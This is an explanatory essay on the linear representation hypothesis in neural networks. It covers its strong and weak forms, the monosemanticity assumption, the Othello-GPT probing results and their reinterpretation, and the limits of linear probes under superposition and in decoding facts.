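# The linear representation hypothesis: its strong and weak forms, and whether current methods can tell a false hypothesis from a true one with uninterpretable features

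## What the strong and weak hypotheses claim, and why a failed search is ambiguous

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that neural networks store the variables they compute with as directions in their internal activity. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does by examining the numbers inside it, and many of its tools assume some version of the LRH. If a language model stores "this text is in French" along one fixed direction, a researcher can read that variable with simple linear algebra and change it by adding a vector. The same tools may miss a variable stored in some other form.

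Researchers have found many such directions, but whether nearly everything in a network has this form is still an open question. A failed search does not answer it. The network may store the variable non-linearly, or it may have a direction that nobody recognises because what it tracks means nothing to people.

### The vocabulary, on a plane

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. In a large language model the list has thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. With two numbers, a *direction* is a fixed vector on a plane, such as $w_1 = (1, 0)$, and the amount of $w_1$ in an activation $h$ is the projection $w_1^\top h$. The amount is 2 for the activation $(2, 0)$ and −1 for $(-1, 1.73)$. A *feature* is a variable that the network computes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. A *concept* is a variable that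 a researcher has named and labelled in data. The two need not match, and much of the trouble with the hypothesis comes from confusing them.

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions. For example, a plane can hold three feature directions 120 degrees apart, $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If only the first feature is on, at strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and ignoring the negative values recovers the correct feature and strength. If the first two features are both on at strength 2, the activation is their sum, $(1, 1.73)$, and the projections are 1, 1 and −2. The same rule now finds the right features but at half their strength, an error called interference. In thousands of dimensions, a network can fit far more directions that are almost at right angles, so interference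 stays small as long as few features are on at once. It is unproven that large language models do this. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual evidence, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can arise without superposition.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a labelled concept from activations. Suppose French texts produce activations near $(2, 0)$ and other texts produce activations near $(-1, 1.73)$ or $(-1, -1.73)$. Training might produce the rule "project onto $(1, 0)$ and subtract 0.5", which gives about 1.5 for French and about −1.5 for the rest.

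A *steering vector* changes the model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Subtracting the average non-French activation from the average French one gives $(3, 0)$, and adding that to a non-French activation moves it to the French side of the probe's boundary. The test is whether the model then writes French. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) explains that most steering methods add such a vector at a chosen layer and position while the model runs, and rely on the idea that concepts like truthfulness or refusal are directions.

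Probes and steering vectors both need a researcher to name the concept first, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on these methods, describes the rebuilt activation as a weighted sum of the decoder's columns, so that each column is a candidate feature direction. Each learned direction, together with the rule for when it is active, is a *latent*. An SAE whose three latents matched $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ would turn $(2, 0)$ into the code $(2, 0, 0)$ and rebuild it exactly, but would turn the two-feature activation $(1, 1.73)$ into $(1, 1, 0)$ and rebuild only half of it. A person then looks at the inputs that activate each latent and tries to say what it means.

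### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea was around before it had a name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues reported regularities in the word vectors of a recurrent language model. For example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that adding a single gender vector would turn "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". The finding was fragile, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy tests of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

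Later work generalised the arithmetic from words to whole layers. In the version that Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give, a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of their vectors:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on input $x$. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used it in *Toy Models of Superposition* for the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted papers on Google Scholar that use the phrase: two new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

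Agreement on the phrase hid disagreement on its meaning. Victor Veitch, who has worked on the theory, says in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he soon gave up asking whether the hypothesis was true and started asking what it meant, since the literature contains at least three different things under the name. A paper he wrote with Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe separates them:

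- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in the concept differ by the same vector, $v \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{king})$.
- Measurement: the projection $\mathrm{emb}(x)^\top v$ gives the value of the concept.
- Intervention: adding $v$ changes the concept, $\mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) + \alpha v \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{queen})$.

The three are easy to connect on paper. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises the measured value by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$, so a vector that measures a concept also moves the measurement. But moving a measurement is not the same as moving the model's behaviour. At the last layer there is a good reason for the two to coincide. A language model scores each possible next word $y$ by the product of its final activation with an output vector for that word, $\mathrm{unemb}(y)$, and it follows that

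$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \mathrm{emb}(x)^\top \big(\mathrm{unemb}(\text{queen}) - \mathrm{unemb}(\text{king})\big).$$

How much the model favours "queen" over "king" is therefore a projection by construction. No such identity holds in earlier layers, because later layers still apply non-linear operations to their output. Yet Lee and colleagues observe that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the theory covers least (one study of a 28-layer model had its best results at layer 15).

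### Two strengths of claim, and a separate claim about meaning

Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The weak LRH is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong LRH is that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith borrowed the word *atom* for a direction that the network uses as one unit, so that he could discuss such directions without assuming they stand for anything a person would recognise.

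Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and he did not think that evidence for the first adds up to evidence for the second. This seems right, because linear tools would keep finding linear features whether directions make up nearly all of a network or only a small, convenient part of it. He later granted in the comments that even "well supported" was a little generous, since the evidence shows that people can often find a direction for something, which is weaker than showing that many features are directions.

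More usefully, he identified a third assumption that people usually make along with the other two without stating it. The *monosemanticity assumption* is that each atom has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Researchers make it whenever they grade an SAE by how many of its latents a person can explain from the texts that activate them. The LRH does not require this assumption, because a network could represent all its variables as directions even if no one could put those variables into words.

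If the strong LRH and monosemanticity both hold, every feature is a direction and every direction has a plain meaning. A long enough catalogue of directions would then describe the network completely, and a developer could in principle make a system safe by checking each entry. Smith's post criticizes that plan, which he found in *Toy Models of Superposition* and in later work that followed from it. He argues that a system can have knowledge that isn't separately represented anywhere, as when a chess program prefers a move only because of a deep search. He also argues that "a single meaning" is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is one meaning or a bundle of breeds, and if a network has directions for both "dog" and "greyhound", it is unclear which is the simple one.

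Since format and meaning are independent, four combinations are possible.

| | People can say what it means | People cannot say what it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A direction** | The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet | A loop counter in some internal procedure |
| **Some other form** | Position in a sequence, in certain recurrent networks | The same loop counter, kept in the length of the activation |

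Anthropic's researchers found a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store an item's position in a concentric, onion-like arrangement instead of along a line.

The examples in the right column are thought experiments because nobody can report a feature as uninterpretable without first finding it by some route other than its meaning. In Smith's loop counter example, a program that repeats a step $n$ times needs a variable to keep count. The variable has a simple, definite function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might dedicate a direction to such a counter, and a researcher who collected the texts that activate it would see no pattern. Smith allowed one near-exception, a feature for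 "the $n$th item in a list", which he believed someone had observed, but it is still a feature of the input because it counts items in the text.

The counter also shows that "uninterpretable" comes in degrees, since it makes no sense in isolation but does to anyone who knows the program it belongs to. Smith found a milder case while studying how small language models match verbs to nouns in relative clauses. Several SAE latents marked singular or plural within that mechanism, but the texts that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested something narrower. So some latents that seem to have no clear meaning may have a clear role that their top-activating texts don't reveal. It is unknown whether networks also contain atoms that would stay opaque even if every circuit around them were understood.

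In an example of the last cell, the network stores the count as the length of the activation, regardless of its direction. Then $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(-3, 0)$ all mean "three". Projecting them onto $(1, 0)$ gives 3, 0 and −3, and no other direction gives all three the same value. A linear probe would fail even if the researcher had the right labels, which no one would think to write.

### The exchange under the post

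A commenter who had just co-written a paper on steering wrote that existing techniques could not yet tell whether the strong LRH is false or holds for features that people cannot interpret. The two possibilities differ in concept, the commenter said, but the evidence might be the same for both. The paper, Tan, Chanin and colleagues' *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), found that many of the concepts it tested steered poorly. The commenter took this as weak evidence that the model did not represent those concepts linearly, and so as even weaker evidence against the strong LRH, but called this "definitely not a rigorous conclusion".

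It is worth spelling out why it isn't rigorous. The steering experiments began with concepts that people had named. Suppose one of them fails to steer. Perhaps the model has a feature for it and stores it non-linearly, which would count against the strong LRH. Perhaps the model has no such feature at all, and produces the behaviour from a dozen other variables, each a perfectly good direction that nobody has a name for. Then the strong LRH could be true to the letter. The experiment looks the same either way. (A third possibility is duller: the direction exists, and the recipe for extracting the vector was poor.)

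Smith agreed that the two hypotheses are logically independent. A network could have only interpretable features but represent them in a more complicated way than linearly, it could work mostly with directions that are very hard to understand, or both ideas could be the wrong way to describe it. He also agreed that it is hard to design an experiment that tests the LRH alone, and thought the field should prioritize stating a strong version with sharp predictions. He suggested one such prediction, that if a network has a true set of atoms, a wide enough and well enough tuned SAE ought to converge on it, perhaps with a visible jump in the curves as the settings change. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models, which made him pessimistic about the stronger versions.

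Another reader asked what experiment could, in principle, separate the two cases. One reply was that the field first needs a definition of "feature" that does not rely on human interpretation. Smith was more hopeful, replying that a structure that clearly does some algorithmic job but does not fit the picture of atoms would count against the strong claim. Such a test could show that the strong claim is false but not that it is true, and it requires a non-linear structure that researchers understand well enough to say what job it does. If they find none, the network may have none, or it may have some that they cannot understand, so a failed search leaves the question open.

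A successful search with an SAE is ambiguous too. Smith imagined a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough latents might learn nine, one for each pairing of colour and shape, such as red circle. Each would have an obvious meaning, but none would be a unit that the model uses. A wide enough SAE could even learn one latent for each example in its data. Interpretability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being an atom.

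In a later review of the post for the LessWrong forum's annual retrospective, Smith said he should have been more confident and titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". His main reason was a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. He thought this was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. He called the model of atoms without assumed meanings more defensible and more interesting, though he remained sceptical of it. The regress seems to concern the meaning of features rather than their format. It gives no reason to think that a network keeps its variables anywhere other than along directions, so it doesn't affect the commenter's dilemma.

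### All, most, some

Part of the dilemma comes from the wording. The three quantifiers in Smith's two definitions behave very differently under test.

A single counterexample would refute the claim that all features a network uses are stored as directions. Lee and colleagues state the strong LRH in this form and conclude that published counterexamples have already shown it to be false. But they omit Smith's alternative, "or the vast majority", which a handful of counterexamples does not refute.

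"The vast majority" is a proportion, but nobody has said what it is a proportion of. In a network with 1,000 features, of which 990 are directions and ten are not, 99% of the features are linear. But if each of the 990 is active on one input in a thousand and the other ten are active on every input, an average input activates about one linear feature and ten non-linear ones, so only about 9% of the active features are linear. Weighting each feature by its effect on the output would give another figure. The total number of features is also unknown. Chris Olah, of Anthropic's interpretability team, estimated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that an SAE with 13 million features had probably missed at least a hundred times as many, because Claude could answer questions about San Francisco street corners for which no latent had been found. As Smith noted, that inference assumes that a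 model can represent something only by having a direction for it.

The weak form, which claims only that some features are linear, has the opposite problem. One good example makes it true, and no number of counterexamples makes it false, because a defender can always answer that the failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues consider the weak form harder to handle for this reason, and note that most of the literature relies on it. Support for one case also doesn't carry over to the next. "Gender" means the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and gender bias in sentences about nurses in another. Models also keep changing, so a result about one network's activations may not hold for its successor.

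Their remedy is to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true and to ask it of one case at a time. Fix a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a feature $f$ and a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. Describe the feature by a function $y_f$ that gives the right label for each input, a loss $\ell_f$ that scores mistakes, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The model linearly represents the feature there if a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ exist such that

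$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

In the French example, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the claim requires some linear probe at that layer to be right on at least 95% of the inputs. The claim may hold for news articles but fail for legal contracts, or hold at layer 15 but fail at layer 3, and each of these is a definite result.

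This first condition is about whether the feature becomes readable, which Lee and colleagues call formation. The second is about whether the model uses the feature. It is tested by intervening on a representation that meets the first condition, for example by adding a vector to the activation, and checking whether the model's output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. Probing alone can support a claim about formation, but a claim about use requires an intervention, because a probe could read information about a text's language just as well if no later layer used it.

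Unlike the slogan, the definition makes individual claims testable, but it does not cover the right-hand column of the table. In practice, the function $y_f$ comes from a person who has labelled a concept. If the test fails, we can conclude that this concept is not linearly readable at this place in this model, but the model may still use some other variable that is. Lee and colleagues also allow the activity of an SAE latent as a target, which needs no human name. But the usual kind of SAE computes its latents from the activation with a linear map and a threshold, so a linear map will read them well almost by construction.

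Other definitions rule out uninterpretable features from the start. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a human-interpretable concept and affects behaviour related to it. Under this definition, the strong LRH becomes a claim about human concepts only. That is reasonable for a survey concerned with monitoring and control, but it means the strong LRH may be a different hypothesis in different papers.

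### What "linear" has to mean

Even when the quantifier and the feature are specified, a finding can count for or against the hypothesis depending on what "linear" means. Olah argued in the same Anthropic update that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second claim was much deeper. It means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity.

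A feature can satisfy both and still need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents compass headings on a circle, with north at $(0, 1)$, east at $(1, 0)$ and north-east at $(0.71, 0.71)$. Doubling the vector for north gives $(0, 2)$, a stronger "north", and features in other dimensions can be added without changing the heading. A single direction can't represent every heading, so the feature breaks the one-dimensional rule, but it is still linear in Olah's sense. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, and each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. A researcher who trained a probe for "north" would find the direction $(0, 1)$, with a weaker reading for north-east, and might never notice the circle.

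Whether such circles refute the strong LRH therefore depends partly on how one defines a feature. Lee and colleagues list the circular representation of weekdays in language models among the counterexamples. Olah calls it a *multi-dimensional linear feature* and thinks most interpretability work could adapt to it with little change. Smith, in the comments, counted it as evidence against independent one-dimensional features, and said the strong hypothesis could be rescued with enough "epicycles" or a vaguer definition of "feature". His worry is fair, but Olah's definition does exclude some representations. One is the loop counter stored in the length of the activation, where a longer vector means a different number rather than a stronger presence of the same feature. Olah wrote that if networks relied on that kind of storage, it would be "back to the drawing board", and basic questions such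 as how to interpret a network's weights would be open again.

A probe also cannot fully check Olah's two properties. *Beyond Decodability*, a study of image models, found that a linear classifier could often read off the parts of a scene from networks trained from scratch, even though the representation as a whole was not a sum of vectors for those parts. It also found that these networks then failed on new combinations. Such networks would pass Lee and colleagues' test for formation without meeting Olah's requirement that features add.

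## The Othello network: a failed linear probe and a wrong choice of concept

In 2022, researchers trained linear probes on a small network that plays the board game Othello. The probes did badly, and the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. The next year, another researcher found that the same network did store the board linearly, but in terms of a different variable from the one the probes had looked for. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable, even when the feature is linear and people can understand it.

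In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so reconstructing the position from a list of moves requires keeping track of the flips.

### A board that linear probes could not read

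In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves, and on new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

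If the network keeps track of the board, a probe might be able to read the board from its activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer. Linear probes on a network with random weights were wrong 27% to 29% of the time, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could use. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer, but about 26% of the time on the random network.

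They then tested whether the network uses the information that the non-linear probe reads. They took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state for that square. If the altered position had eight legal moves, for example, they compared those moves with the network's top eight predictions and counted the mistakes. Unedited activations gave 2.68 mistakes on average, and edited ones gave 0.12. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 mistakes.

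Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". This was reasonable at the time, because the variable was one that people understand, there was good evidence that the network used it, and their linear probes could not read it. It looked very much like the counterexample Smith would later ask for, a structure that has a clear function but is not represented as directions.

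### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the other description in about 20 hours of work, which he wrote up in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He found it by looking at individual neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd moves to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2, and on even moves to the same two squares with the colours swapped. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so in both cases the neuron was detecting that D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

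Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. If every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's. A network that stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" can therefore use one set of rules for every turn, while a network that stores each disc as black or white would need two.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically on the same trained network. (Martin Wattenberg was also an author of the original study.) They trained linear probes on 3.5 million games to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

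| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the more powerful nonlinear one at every layer. But comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them, because their baselines differ. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network, while the figures from Li and colleagues imply over 70%.

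The new directions also worked for editing. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector to the activations at each layer to turn an opponent's disc into the mover's own. This left 0.10 mistakes per case, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02, against 0.11 for the gradient method. They also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier positions, that attended only to the mover's past moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study of Othello networks, also found a linear board representation and changed the predicted moves by editing it. The network in that study seemed to develop and use the representation about halfway through its layers.

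### Why the first probes failed

The failure follows from some algebra. For a square with a disc on it, let $c = +1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white. Let $t = +1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. Then $m = c \cdot t$ is $+1$ when the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ when it belongs to the opponent. Since $t^2 = 1$, multiplying both sides of $m = c \cdot t$ by $t$ gives $c = m \cdot t$.

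Suppose the network stores $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another. Whatever weights a linear probe has, its output is then

$$s = \alpha m + \beta t + \gamma.$$

There are four possible cases:

| $m$ | $t$ | $c = m \cdot t$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

If all four cases are equally common, the average of $c \cdot m$ equals the average of $t$, which is zero. The average of $c \cdot t$ equals the average of $m$, which is also zero, and the average of $c$ is zero too. The output $s$ therefore has no correlation with colour for any choice of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the standard example of a function that no linear classifier can compute. A threshold can still get three of the four cases right, by answering "black" only when $m + t$ is greater than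 1. But researchers usually train probes to minimise squared error or cross-entropy, and on these four cases both are lowest when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, so the trained probe does no better than chance.

Turns alternate, so $t$ is close to balanced. But $m$ is probably "yours" more than half the time, because the opponent has just placed a disc and flipped at least one other. If so, a probe can do slightly better than chance by predicting the colour of the player who has just moved.

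The algebra also explains why the linear colour probes scored no higher than they did. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, so a linear probe can read it. In their data, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the other 47% would score about $53 + 23.5 = 76.5\%$. Nanda and colleagues' colour probes levelled off at 75%, and Li and colleagues' best one reached 79.6%. The linear probes seem to have learned where the discs were and almost nothing about their colour.

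A non-linear probe with one hidden layer can do the missing multiplication, because $c = |m + t| - 1$ in all four cases and two hidden units can compute an absolute value. Nanda guessed that the original probe had learned to do this. He also tested the general idea by training a linear probe for colour on only odd moves, where $t$ is always $+1$ and colour is therefore the same as "mine". The probe was almost perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even moves once he flipped its answers.

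This also explains why the first editing experiment succeeded without revealing the format. The turn is fixed within a single position, so changing the colour the probe predicts for a disc means changing $m$. Gradient descent through the non-linear probe could do that by pushing the activation along the "mine" direction, so both methods may have made much the same edit.

Conversely, if a network stored $c$ and $t$ along directions, "mine" would look non-linear. So a linear probe's failure on a concept is evidence only about that concept. The network may still represent linearly all the variables from which it could compute the concept.

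### How far relabelling can go

If a failed probe can always be blamed on the label, the hypothesis could become untestable, because a defender can try one label after another until a probe works and then count that as confirmation. Nanda and colleagues discuss a version of this problem with an example from Wattenberg. Suppose a network that computes gravitational force has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One researcher would call this a non-linear representation of distance, while another would call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

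The evidence in the Othello case went beyond a better probe score. The neuron and the attention heads followed the same division into mine and yours, and neither finding came from a probe. Nanda also reports that before the result, in a separate discussion with Wattenberg, Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg expected a truly non-linear one. Because Olah's prediction about a published anomaly was correct, it gives the linear representation hypothesis some support. Nanda called the result moderate evidence for linear representations in general, but warned that Othello is far simpler than language and that the network was probably larger than the task required.

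"Mine" and "yours" are ordinary words, so the question was settled once somebody thought of them. Without such words, the first result could have been accepted for years. The neuron in layer 5 would have looked like another unit with no clear meaning, and the non-linear probe would have remained the best available account of how the network represented the board. The 2022 results would therefore have looked the same if the network had used an uninterpretable linear feature. Researchers resolved the ambiguity by studying the parts of the network that read the variable, which worked partly because those parts turned out to be simple.

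Nanda and colleagues also found directions for which discs the latest move flipped, a second feature that few people would have thought to label. Linear probes for "flipped" reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy suited to rare labels) of 96 by layer 4. Subtracting the "flipped" vector for a disc that had just changed sides reduced mistakes about the resulting legal moves from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. They called the encoding unexpected because a transformer has too few layers to go through a whole game using flips to update the board one move at a time, as a person might.

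### Stored along a direction but not readable along one

Superposition alone can make a linear probe fail, even when the label is right and the network stores the feature as a direction. In the earlier example, three feature directions lie on a plane, 120 degrees apart. To recover the strength of the first feature, a linear probe would have to output 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$ and $w_3$. No linear probe can do this, because the three vectors add up to zero, so its outputs for them must also add up to zero rather than 1.

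A non-linear method can still recover the strengths. For the activation $(1, 1.73)$, simple projection halved the strengths of the two active features. Searching for the smallest set of non-negative strengths that reproduces the activation gives the correct values of 2, 2 and 0.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, express this difference as two separate claims. *Linear representation* means that $h$ is a weighted sum of feature vectors, $h = \sum_i z_i a_i$. *Linear accessibility* means that every feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ for which $b_i^\top h$ is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the feature's strength $z_i$. Researchers have often treated the two as equivalent.

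They then ask how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs in order to hold $m$ features of which at most $k$ are on at once. If any decoding method is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that $d$ of the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. For linear probes, with the permitted error held fixed, Garg and colleagues prove that $d$ of the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that it must be at least of the order of

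$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}.$$

The $k^2$ comes from interference. If up to $k$ active features can push a probe's reading the same way, the error from each has to stay below $\varepsilon / k$. Random directions overlap that little only when $d$ is around $\log m / (\varepsilon / k)^2 = k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$. For a layer with a million features, going from 50 to 100 active features slightly less than doubles the dimensions that a non-linear decoder needs, but multiplies the dimensions that linear probes need by between three and four.

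If a layer's size falls between the two requirements, every feature can be a direction, but no set of linear probes can read them all. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for probes that only have to classify a feature as on or off, so adding a threshold does not help. At these sizes, the strong LRH would be true as a claim about storage, but some probes would still fail.

Trained models are probably not in this regime often. The lower bound applies when the probes have to work for every combination of $k$ features, but real text contains only some combinations, so a network could give overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together. The next layer also begins with a linear map, so a feature that a linear probe cannot read would be equally hard for that layer to pick out in one step. Training should therefore favor keeping a variable linearly accessible if the network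 uses it soon afterward. Still, a researcher cannot rule out this cause from a linear probe's failure alone.

### Facts that models know and linear maps miss

In Othello there is an explanation for the failed probe. For some facts in language models there are several candidates, and none has won.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which connects Miles Davis to the trumpet. By the middle layers, a model's activation at the end of the name "Miles Davis" already contains a good deal about him. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether the rest of the computation, from that activation $s$ to the final activation $o$ that produces the word "trumpet", amounts to one linear map plus an offset:

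$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

They calculated $W$ from the model itself instead of training it in the usual way. For each of eight example subjects, they measured how small changes in $s$ change $o$, and then they averaged the resulting matrices. This procedure underestimates the size of the changes, and the factor $\beta$ corrects for that. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often it gave the same first word as the full model.

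Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map's output matched the model's on a majority of subjects. Inverting the map also let them edit facts, for example by changing the activation for Miles Davis so that the model output "guitar". But for other relations, such as a company and its CEO, the map mostly failed even though the model's answers were correct. They took this as a sign of non-linear computation.

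Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) later connected the differences to training data. They found linear maps for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and CEOs. Lee and colleagues list the study as evidence on both sides. These results help predict when a linear map is likely to exist, but they don't show what the model does in the other cases.

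Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on the language model OLMo-3-7B. The map matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father. They then tried to predict these scores without using the relations. For each subject, they took the neutral prompt "{} is known for", applied a similar averaged matrix to the subject's activation, and checked how highly the model's answer to the actual question ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success. That success may therefore depend largely on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's activation, rather than on the relation itself.

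But the CEO relation does not fit this pattern well. Its linear map scored 26 percentage points below what the ranking predicted, and the maps for fathers and mothers fell short by even more. All three relations have hundreds of possible answers, and almost no two subjects share one. Relations with a handful of possible answers did better than predicted. Gender has only two, so a crude map can succeed. Some successes also mean little because the test checks only the first word of the answer. When asked where a person studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produced that word would have scored well.

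The recipe may also be at fault. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses more examples per relation and trains a linear map to produce the vector for the answer word. It reports that language models encode these vectors linearly, whereas Hernandez and colleagues reported that they do not. At the best layer, the average score was 0.58 for facts about companies and 0.69 for facts about people. A map would score 1 if the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. These scores are far above chance, but they are averages over many facts and don't settle the question for CEOs.

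The failure on CEOs has at least three possible causes. The model may store the CEO in the company's activation along directions that can't be found from only eight examples. It may store the CEO there in a non-linear form. Or it may not store the CEO there at all, and instead retrieve the name in a later layer when the question requires it. In that last case, the failure would not be evidence about whether the model's features are linear.

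### What a successful probe shows

Successful probes are easy to over-interpret too, and one reason is that high-dimensional spaces make separation easy. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling $N$ points with two labels a plane through the origin can separate. For points in general position in $d$ dimensions (roughly, with no accidental alignments), the number is

$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{j}.$$

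There are $2^N$ possible labellings of $N$ points. With $d = 2$, the formula gives 4 separable labellings out of 4 for two points, and $2(1 + 3) = 8$ out of 16 for four points. In any dimension, all labellings of up to $d$ points are separable, and exactly half are separable at $2d$ points. Othello-GPT's activations have 512 dimensions, so if somebody labelled 512 of them by tossing a coin, some linear probe would always fit the labels perfectly. With 1,024 activations this would happen half the time, and with 2,048 almost never.

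A perfect fit to a few hundred training examples is therefore no evidence of a linear representation when the model's activations have thousands of dimensions. This objection doesn't apply to the Othello probes, because they were trained on millions of games and tested on games outside the training data.

Held-out data do not always protect against memorisation, though. In language, the same words occur in the training and test texts, so a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising which label goes with which word. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a *control task*. The researcher gives every word a random label, the same one each time the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. Suppose a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on the random labels. The 27-point difference, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, suggests that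 the probe found structure it could not have memorised. If a larger probe scored 97% and 93%, the evidence for such structure would be much weaker.

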